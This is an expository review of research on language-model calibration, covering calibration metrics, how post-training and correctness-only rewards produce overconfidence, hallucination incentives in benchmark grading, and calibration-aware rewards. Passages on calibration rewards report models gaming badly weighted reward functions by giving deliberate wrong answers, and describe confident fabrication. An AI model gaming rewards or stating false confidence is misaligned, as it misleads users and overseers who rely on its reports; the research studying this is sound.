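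Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep several views in the default. The developer has to decide how often each view should appear, and training then maximises reward while keeping the model close to those shares. In their tests, this improved reward on one cultural divide and brought the mix of views on another closer to the target.

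## Whether a model's probabilities match its accuracy

Post-training moves probability onto fewer answers, which affects both the variety of a model's answers and its confidence in them. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Confidence is easiest to measure on multiple-choice questions, because the answer is a single token, such as A or B, and the network computes a probability for each option.

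### Two measures of error

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten groups that each span ten percentage points. If group m contains $n_m$ of the N answers,

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 42 are right, and 40 answers with confidence 0.6, of which 24 are right. Accuracy is 0.7 in the first group, which is 0.2 below the confidence, and 0.6 in the second, which matches the confidence. Weighting each gap by the group's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

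A model can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero and still be useless. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that assigns 25% to each of four options on every question. Its accuracy is also 25%, so its ECE is zero, but it does no better than guessing.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence $f_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

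$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

In the example with 100 answers, the Brier score is 0.246. Lowering the first group's confidence to 0.7 would reduce the ECE to zero but the Brier score only to 0.222, because right and wrong answers within each group would still have the same confidence.

### Why likelihood training should produce calibration

A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. The loss used in pretraining has this property. If an answer is right with probability p and the model gives it probability q, the expected loss is

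$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest at q = p. For p = 0.7, the loss is 0.76 at q = 0.9 and 0.61 at q = 0.7. A network that regularly gives 0.9 to answers that are right 70% of the time could therefore reduce its loss by giving them 0.7. Training should remove such gaps wherever the network can learn to recognise them.

This argument applies only to single tokens, but an answer can have many wordings, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore measured confidence in an answer's meaning rather than its wording. They sampled 50 responses to each question at temperature 1, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses name Paris, the confidence is 70%.

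Their argument for why base models should be calibrated in this sense has three steps:

1. Suppose answers with 70% confidence are right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every wording of the top answer by $e^{-0.44}$ and rescaling would turn 70% into 60% and lower the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind, based only on its confidence, would lower its loss.
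2. They assume that pretraining leaves no improvement that would be easy for the network to learn.
3. The adjustment is easy to learn if the network can predict, before the first token, how often its response will end in each answer. Otherwise it has no basis for deciding how much to change the probability of an opening such as "It's".

Only the first step has a full proof. The theory predicts calibration when a base model answers directly, in a word or a sentence. It gives no reason to expect calibration when the model reasons first, because the model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation in advance. It also gives no reason to expect calibration after preference training or reinforcement learning, which don't use this loss. Calibration may also fail on TruthfulQA, because its questions about common misconceptions are unlike most of the training text.

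Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. When base models reasoned step by step on school math problems, they were underconfident. The most common answer to a problem was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the 50 responses to that problem.

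A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B also supports the theory. The base model and a version trained on example responses using the pretraining loss were better calibrated than a version with further preference training (DPO). The researchers also trained small add-ons to predict a model's final answers from the question alone. Models whose answers the add-ons predicted well tended to be better calibrated, as the third step implies.

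The evidence is strongest for base models, where the theory makes a definite prediction. The theory predicts only that post-trained models may be poorly calibrated, so a well-calibrated one would not have contradicted it.

### From image classifiers to GPT-4

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that modern image classifiers could be severely overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference in calibration between these classifiers and base language models to training practice. Developers of image classifiers often keep training to reduce the number of mistakes, even after the loss on new images has started to rise, whereas developers of language models monitor the loss and stop before it rises.

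Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that larger models were better calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found no such improvement with size, but they measured confidence in the meaning of an answer rather than the probability of a single option. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 drew wide attention to the effect of post-training. Its plots showed that the model's confidence matched its accuracy much less closely after post-training than before.

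### Drift over long texts

Good calibration on short answers doesn't guarantee it over a long text. If a model's probabilities were accurate, its own writing would be about as predictable to it as human writing. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, found that generated text becomes less predictable to the model as it gets longer. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text, but its own long samples reached the equivalent of 61.2. For an LSTM, the figures were 58.3 and 93.1.

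Even a very accurate model can drift this way. Suppose a model's loss is at most ε per word above the best possible. For a text of T words and a vocabulary of M words, Braverman and colleagues show that the gap between the entropy of its own text and its loss on human text is at most about

$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon T}\,\log M$$

With ε = 0.001, T = 1,000 and M = 50,000, this limit is about 15, but the entropy per word cannot exceed log M, which is about 10.8. A tiny average error on human text therefore guarantees almost nothing about long generated text.

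A model with too much entropy is underconfident, and one with too little is overconfident. Cao and colleagues found overconfidence in the largest instruction-tuned models they tested. In the base models they tested, the temperature needed to correct the drift was similar across model sizes.

### What post-training does to the probabilities

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, June 2026) separates the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, the markers that show which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. The researchers tested six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They compared each base model with its post-trained version, run with and without the chat format. The table shows the ECE.

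| Model | Base | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training caused most of the increase in ECE, adding 0.131 on average, while the chat format added another 0.027. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 percentage points with post-training and 1.1 with the chat format. Gemma 3 4B answered 58% of the questions correctly with the chat format, so an ECE of 0.42 is about what it would have if it gave a probability of nearly 100% to every answer it chose.

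The effect of the chat format depends on how researchers measure confidence. In a second test, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence. Post-training again raised the ECE in all six models, but adding the chat format raised it in three and lowered it in the other three.

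### Greater confidence in its own answers

The third factor is whether the answer appears to come from the user or the model. The researchers placed the same proposed answer in either the user's message or the assistant's, then asked the model whether it was correct. They did this for all four options, so the model often had not chosen the answer attributed to it. On average, the model's probability of "true" was 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as its own, and the ECE was 0.098 higher. The gap was generally larger when the model stated its confidence as a percentage or in words.

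Only one of the four options is right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, their sum averaged 135% to 243% when the user supplied the answers and 198% to 315% when the model appeared to have supplied them. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, giving "true" a probability 7.6 points higher when the model appeared to have supplied the answer.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. If models were mainly being sycophantic, they should have been more confident in the user's answers. The researchers recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking about it, which needs no retraining. This lowers confidence and usually reduces the ECE, but it doesn't undo the effects of post-training on the network.

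### Reward models that favour confident wording

One proposed cause of the damage is the reward model, a network trained on human preferences that scores responses during reinforcement learning. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of the same response and added a confidence score from 7 to 10 to one and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, even when the response was bad.

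But training with such a reward model doesn't always increase the calibration error. Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and tested its stated confidence on six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The ECE fell in nine of the 12 comparisons. On school math problems with step-by-step reasoning, it fell from 0.437 to 0.257 because accuracy rose from 55% to 74% while confidence apparently stayed near 100%.

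In a more direct test of the cause, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked the model to state its confidence, so the biased reward model could reward high confidence scores. With this training, the ECE was higher than under ordinary PPO in nine of the 12 comparisons.

To correct the bias, Leng and colleagues score the response without its confidence statement and then adjust the reward:

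$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the response, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. High confidence raises the reward for an above-average response and lowers it for a below-average one. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, this correction reduced the ECE from 0.173 with ordinary PPO to 0.046. However, it did not make confidence better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. With either method, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 58% of the time, compared with 50% if confidence were assigned at random.

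### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues attribute overconfidence in preference-trained models to preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer response A to response B, a model that reflected their preferences would give A 70% of the two responses' combined probability. Preference training often gives A more than that, because small differences in reward can become large differences in probability. Xiao and colleagues argue that this collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not it is right.

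The explanation fits the overconfidence, but the study didn't test whether models with more preference collapse are also worse calibrated. It also used four models known to be badly calibrated. It excluded Meta's own post-trained Llama 3.1 8B because that model did fairly well in the tests, so the size of the problem depends on how developers train their models.

### Rewards for correctness alone

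Reinforcement learning on checkable problems usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and on questions like it the first is right 70% of the time. If the model gives the first answer with probability q, its expected reward is

$$0.7q+0.3(1-q)=0.3+0.4q$$

The reward rises until q = 1, whereas the pretraining loss is lowest at q = 0.7. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) concludes that overconfidence is expected, because this reward is not a proper scoring rule.

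*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured how Qwen3 8B's confidence changed as the model trained on math problems with a reward for correctness. Its average confidence on problems from the 2024 AIME contest rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy also improved, but it became overconfident, including when it was wrong.

When a model states its confidence as a number, a reward for correctness is the same whether the number is 50% or 99%, so the reward doesn't correct overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) blames a broader lack of incentives, since developers train for what benchmarks measure and most benchmarks don't measure calibration.

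### Temperature scaling

The simplest remedy is to choose the temperature that minimises the calibration error on a separate set of questions. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence but leaves the options in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change.

A single temperature can't correct every error. If each question in the first example had two options, reducing the first group's confidence from 0.9 to 0.7 would require a temperature of about 2.6. The same temperature would reduce the second group's confidence from 0.6, which matched its accuracy, to 0.54. The ECE for all 100 answers would fall from 0.12 to about 0.02, but the second group would become underconfident.

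Xiao and colleagues fitted a temperature for each of their four models on 3,000 questions from three datasets. They compared this with calibration-aware fine-tuning, which uses the ordinary loss to train the model to predict the right option on the same questions. The table gives the ECE on new questions from those datasets, then on a different science test.

| Model | After preference training | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
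|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

Temperature scaling removed 42% to 60% of the error on familiar datasets. On the science test, it removed 74% for Vicuna but only 12% for OLMo 2, so a temperature that works for one set of questions may not work for another. Fine-tuning carried over better in two of the four models and also raised accuracy slightly.

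Fine-tuning that raises accuracy can worsen calibration. When Xiao and colleagues also trained the models to predict the text of the questions, the Llama model's accuracy on familiar datasets rose to 83%, compared with 64% for the first kind of fine-tuning. But its ECE was 0.090 instead of 0.024, despite an added penalty for miscalibration, and its accuracy on the science test was no higher. Training only to reduce the calibration error drove the model towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%.

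Some researchers propose that each kind of network has a maximum accuracy it can reach while perfectly calibrated. Beyond that point, higher accuracy would make calibration worse. They don't know where this point lies, so developers can't yet use the theory to decide when to stop training. Their tests also cover only multiple-choice questions.

### Rewards that include calibration

Reinforcement learning can use a proper scoring rule as well. *Narrow Decision Models* describes a reward that is 1 if the chosen option is correct and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave that option. On average, training on this reward moves the probabilities toward a lower Brier score. In the example with two answers, the model would settle at 70% instead of 100%.

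For reasoning models, researchers usually apply the rule to a confidence level that the model states after its answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues subtract the squared error of this stated confidence from the reward for correctness in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). They prove that the model's best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability of being right. They report that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while their version improved it. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning.

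The correctness term is essential. The last column of the table shows the expected reward for an answer that is right with probability p, if the model states the best possible confidence.

| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | Best expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | p |
| Brier score only | −(1 − c)² | −c² | −p(1 − p) |
| Both | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | p² |

With the Brier score alone, an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns −0.21 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model can earn more by giving a wrong answer. With both terms, the expected reward always rises with the probability that the answer is right.

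Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that giving the Brier term more weight than correctness brings the problem back. If the Brier term counts three times as much, an honest attempt at a question with a 20% chance of success earns −0.28 on average, again worse than a deliberate mistake. They observed models exploiting badly designed rewards on some questions in practical datasets.

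A sound reward can still fail if the model always gives the same confidence level. Reinforcement learning rewards only what the model outputs, so a model that outputs 95% confidence after every answer cannot learn that 40% would sometimes earn a higher reward. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, therefore train the model before reinforcement learning on examples that cover the whole range of confidence. The confidence target for each example combines how often the model solves the question with whether that response is correct. Across 16 benchmarks, this reduced calibration errors under five reinforcement learning methods, with similar accuracy.

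Researchers disagree about whether calibration lowers accuracy. Damani and colleagues report improving both, but *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that existing calibration methods lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 8B.

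## Stated confidence and confident wrong answers

When a model writes "I am 95% sure", it generates the number the same way it generates any other text, without looking up the probability it gave to the answer. A model can therefore learn how people usually express confidence without learning when that confidence is justified.

When chat models state their confidence, they seem to imitate the way people give percentages. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that on one test the models stated a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers, much as people do, while fewer than 1% of the token probabilities examined were such multiples. In the three models that allowed a comparison, stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities. But the models had reasoned before answering, which can inflate token probabilities.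 Once a model has reasoned its way to C and written "therefore the answer is", the token C is almost certain to follow, however doubtful the reasoning was.

### Eleven models and six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues preregistered their analysis plan, then tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their favoured answer and were right 79% of the time. The table gives accuracy, then stated confidence, for three of the models on four of the sets.

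| Questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 36% / 86% | 45% / 71% | 97% / 82% |
| True-or-false trivia | 85% / 93% | 84% / 92% | 86% / 83% |
| Reading comprehension | 93% / 79% | 99% / 83% | 98% / 76% |
| Science | 97% / 92% | 97% / 92% | 98% / 83% |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were far too confident on the logic puzzles, which were hard for them, and underconfident on the easy sets. Even the puzzles were easy for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which was underconfident on all four sets. Only 86 logic puzzles remained after cleaning, so the puzzle figures are the least certain.

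In the fifth set, the models judged ready-made answers, 52% of which were correct. Stated confidence averaged 96% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 54% for o3. The prompt presented these answers as the models' own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this kind of framing raises confidence, so it may have inflated some of the results.

### The hard-easy effect

Logic puzzles and science questions differ in more than difficulty. For the sixth set, LifeEval, Michael and colleagues therefore varied the difficulty of a single task. The prompt gives an American's sex and the age the person has already reached. The model predicts the age at death and states the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. If the model predicts age k and the margin is r years, official life tables give the true probability:

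$$P=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r}S_i\,q_i$$

Here $S_i$ is the chance that this person lives to age i, and $q_i$ is the chance of dying at that age. With a one-year margin, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, it averaged 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%.

Psychologists have observed the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is regression to the mean. Suppose half of a model's questions are easy and half are hard, and it answers 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones correctly but can't tell the two kinds apart. If it always states 70% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated overall, but sorting the questions by difficulty would show it to be 20 points overconfident on the hard half and 20 points underconfident on the easy half.

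The same thing happens whenever confidence c follows the true probability p too weakly. If c = a + bp, with b below 1, the gap is

$$c-p=a-(1-b)\,p$$

which is positive for small p and negative for large p. A straight line through the two LifeEval results has a b of about 0.56, and confidence matches the true probability at about 66%.

A hard-easy effect alone therefore doesn't prove that a model uses its information badly. In LifeEval, however, the prompt states the margin, so the models had the information they needed to adjust their confidence. Weak sensitivity to difficulty also doesn't explain why confidence exceeded accuracy by nine points overall, although Michael and colleagues attribute part of that gap to the difficulty of the questions they chose.

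The reasoning models adjusted much better. Their ECE on LifeEval averaged 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models, and their stated confidence correlated with the true probability at 0.94, compared with 0.48. At the other extreme, the overconfidence of Claude Haiku 3 rose almost one for one with difficulty, as it would if the model stated the same confidence every time.

Some of this advantage came from memory. A model acting as judge found strong evidence that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had used figures from the life tables in 71% to 72% of their answers, and o3 in 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never did so and still had an ECE of only 0.040, so memory isn't the whole explanation. Its good calibration on life expectancy did not carry over to the logic puzzles, where it stated 81% confidence and got 42% right.

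### Circuits that inflate stated confidence

Two studies from 2026 examined the internal workings of small networks to find the source of their stated confidence. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had two models with 3 billion parameters answer factual questions and then state their confidence from 0 to 99. They measured how strongly each model favoured high numbers by subtracting the average score of six low numbers from that of six high ones.

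For each wrong answer, the researchers replaced the model's answer in the context with the correct one and left everything else unchanged. In the cases where this sharply reduced the preference for high numbers, they traced which connections inside the network carried the change. About 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, accounted for most of the change. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. The important components were mostly in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across different sets of questions.

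A further test showed that these components do not detect mistakes. One model had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. The researchers replaced this with the correct "politician", the wrong "priest" or the absurd "board game". Across many questions, the three kinds of replacement lowered the preference for high numbers by similar amounts (8.5, 7.7 and 8.7). The circuit seems to raise confidence in whatever the model answered. However, the researchers had selected cases in which substituting the correct answer lowered confidence. In other cases it raised confidence, and the ten most important components were entirely different, so the network may have separate components that do respond to whether an answer is correct.

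To correct the overconfidence, Zhao and colleagues subtracted from the top ten components part of the average difference between the original and altered activations. On PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying popularity, the ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen2.5 3B and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama 3.2 3B. The improvement was smaller on MMLU, where the ECE fell from 0.281 to 0.188 in Qwen and from 0.171 to 0.074 in Llama.

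These results are good causal evidence that the circuit affects stated confidence, but there are easier ways to correct the numbers. Platt scaling uses questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into a corrected probability. It beat the changes to the network in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues reported.

### An internal estimate of accuracy

A network may also contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence conveys. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters attempt each question 50 times. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal vector, to predict the success rate before the model had written anything. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual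 success rate.

A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The two probes weighted the vector in nearly unrelated ways, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. The network therefore contained information about likely success, but this information was largely separate from whatever determined the stated confidence.

When the model only rated its confidence, its internal directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When the prompt asked for a rating and a solution together, the two directions were opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar conclude that reasoning contaminates stated confidence, but their prompt asked for the rating before the solution, so written reasoning can't have distorted the rating. The cause may instead be the expectation of a second task.

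They then used the first probe to correct the stated confidence. For each question, they took the probe's estimate as the target and added or subtracted enough of the stated-confidence direction to reach it on average. The table gives the ECE on math problems.

| Model | Stated confidence | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

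The method needs problems with known answers to train the probe and a separate run in which the model rates its confidence, and the results average 50 ratings per question. The program could show users the probe's estimate directly, and Miao and Ungar did not test whether steering improves on it. The experiment is more useful as evidence about the cause of the error than as a way to correct it, because these models stated inaccurate confidence levels even though their networks contained the information for better ones.

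### Why guessing pays

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains such fabrication in two stages.

The first is pretraining. No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so a model can only memorise them. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a standard estimate of how often facts come up that the text doesn't contain at all. A base model imitates text that states birthdays, so it will state dates in those cases too, and nearly all of them will be wrong. For a large training set, the error rate is at least roughly

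$$\text{error rate}\ \gtrsim\ s-\delta$$

where s is the share of facts that appear once and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once and δ is close to zero, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

This doesn't make fabrication inevitable. A model that answers "I don't know" avoids these errors, but it no longer matches the training text, so δ is large. A large δ is no reason to distrust the model's stated confidence, because δ concerns the probabilities of texts. Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", and the second stage of the argument explains why it often doesn't.

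Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right is then worth 0.2 points on average, which beats abstaining. If a wrong answer costs one point, the same guess is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. With a penalty of k points, an answer that is right with probability p has an expected score of

$$p-k(1-p)$$

which is positive only if p is above k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t, the penalty has to be

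$$k=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They want the main benchmarks, including those for programming, to penalize wrong answers and to state the confidence threshold for answering in the instructions. The penalty would be one point for a threshold of 50%, three for 75% and nine for 90%.

### How much does grading explain?

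The arithmetic is sound, but it is less certain that the way benchmarks award points affects how models behave. Kalai and colleagues examined how benchmarks award points and did not train models under different grading rules. A benchmark affects a model only if developers train on similar rewards or use the scores to choose between versions.

A penalty for wrong answers also works only if the model can distinguish good guesses from bad ones. On the hardest LifeEval questions, the models' stated confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability that their answers were correct was 9.6%. With a confidence threshold of 30%, the penalty would be 0.43 points. A model that used its stated confidence to decide whether to answer would answer these questions and lose about 0.29 points on each, on average. Changing the grading would reveal this overconfidence but not necessarily correct it.

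Guessing is not always harmful. A programmer can test a doubtful piece of code and discard it if it fails, but a reader may have no easy way to check an invented birthday. A penalty for wrong guesses that suits factual questions could therefore make a coding assistant too cautious.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, instead blame training for scoring each output separately. Each of DeepSeek-V3's three dates looks plausible alone, but because they differ, at least two must be wrong. A reward for consistent answers could detect this without requiring the right date. It could also reward a model for repeating the same wrong date, so Pres and colleagues would combine it with ordinary training on correct answers.

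### Accuracy and abstention

Competing models guess at very different rates, so common benchmarks do not make guessing unavoidable. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with a benchmark of difficult factual questions. The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Models got one point for a right answer, lost one for a wrong answer and got zero for declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues' formula gives the same rule for a threshold of 50%.

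The benchmark's hallucination rate has a particular meaning:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}$$

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one, so correct answers are left out of the calculation. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and the other five wrongly has a rate of 100%. A model that answers 20 correctly and 40 wrongly and declines the other 40 has a rate of 50%, although it makes eight times as many errors.

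In November 2025, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Grok 4 was the most accurate, but Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at just over a quarter. The rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high.

Models have improved greatly since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it than on the old version, but its results are still higher than the earlier ones. The table lists the top three entries for each measure. Some models appear at more than one reasoning setting.

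| Rank | Accuracy | Hallucination rate (lowest first) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 |
| 2 | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Claude Opus 5.5 (max), 48 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh), 66% | Command A+, 14% | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 46 |

No model is in the top three for both accuracy and hallucination rate. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Claude Fable 5.1 must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or about 69% of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's scores imply that it got about 59% right and fewer than 5% wrong. Gemini answered fewer questions correctly than Claude but had a higher net score because it made far fewer errors.

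A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so a lower rate isn't always better. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, a model should attempt any question it has more than a 50% chance of answering correctly, and some of those answers will be wrong.

### Rewards for calibrated statements

Developers can also put the penalty into training. Damani and colleagues subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence from the reward. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and for two thirds of the questions they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. The table shows accuracy and ECE on these questions and on six other datasets.

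| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

This is more direct evidence about incentives than a survey of benchmarks. Rewarding only correctness made calibration worse on the other datasets. Adding the calibration term made it much better with almost no loss of accuracy, though an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. On the questions used for training, the ECE fell even without the calibration term, because accuracy rose. Using a second model to judge the answers worked nearly as well, but it requires running two large models.

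Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic rule behind the pretraining loss would again reward deliberate mistakes, because the logarithmic rule has no limit on how badly an answer can score. An honest answer with a 20% chance of being right would earn 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake.

A reward also has little effect on confidence levels that a model rarely states. When Wang and colleagues sampled responses from three recent open models, fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 50%. During reinforcement learning, the pressure to state confidence level i more often is

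$$\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

where $\pi_i$ is how often the model already states it, $u_i$ is the average reward it earns there and J is the model's average reward overall. If $\pi_i$ is close to zero, so is the pressure.

After training with Damani and colleagues' reward, Qwen3 8B was 39.1% less accurate on the harder of two sets of math problems, but its stated confidence was only 9.7% lower, so the hard-easy effect had persisted. An extra stage of training on varied examples reduced the expected calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086 on math benchmarks and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects.

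Wang and colleagues also say that the reward alone doesn't improve how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Their test results don't fully support this. On math benchmarks, right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones in 72% of pairs before any training and in 82% after training with the reward. The extra stage raised this to 86%.

### Teaching confidence from examples

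Training on examples can also fail completely, as it did in Cacioli's (2026) *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, a preregistered attempt to teach Gemma 3 4B to state how reliable its answers were. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the confidence it was trained to state, from 5% for none to 95% for ten.

Cacioli kept only the questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with a target confidence of 95%, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence. After training, it gave near-maximum confidence to 98% of its answers, and its accuracy on new questions fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the right answer had higher confidence in 51% of pairs, which is close to chance, compared with 55%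 before training.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the original plan, and the figure rose to 77%. When he shuffled the targets among the questions as a control, the figure stayed at 50%, so the model had learned something about its own accuracy and not just a format.

But the retrained model now stated a confidence of either 5% or 95% for almost every answer. Answers with 5% confidence were right 22% of the time and those with 95% were right 77% of the time, so both numbers were too extreme. Accuracy again fell to about 50%. A linear probe on the original model had separated right answers from wrong ones in 81% of pairs. That was slightly better than the retrained model's stated confidence, and the probe didn't change any of the original model's answers.
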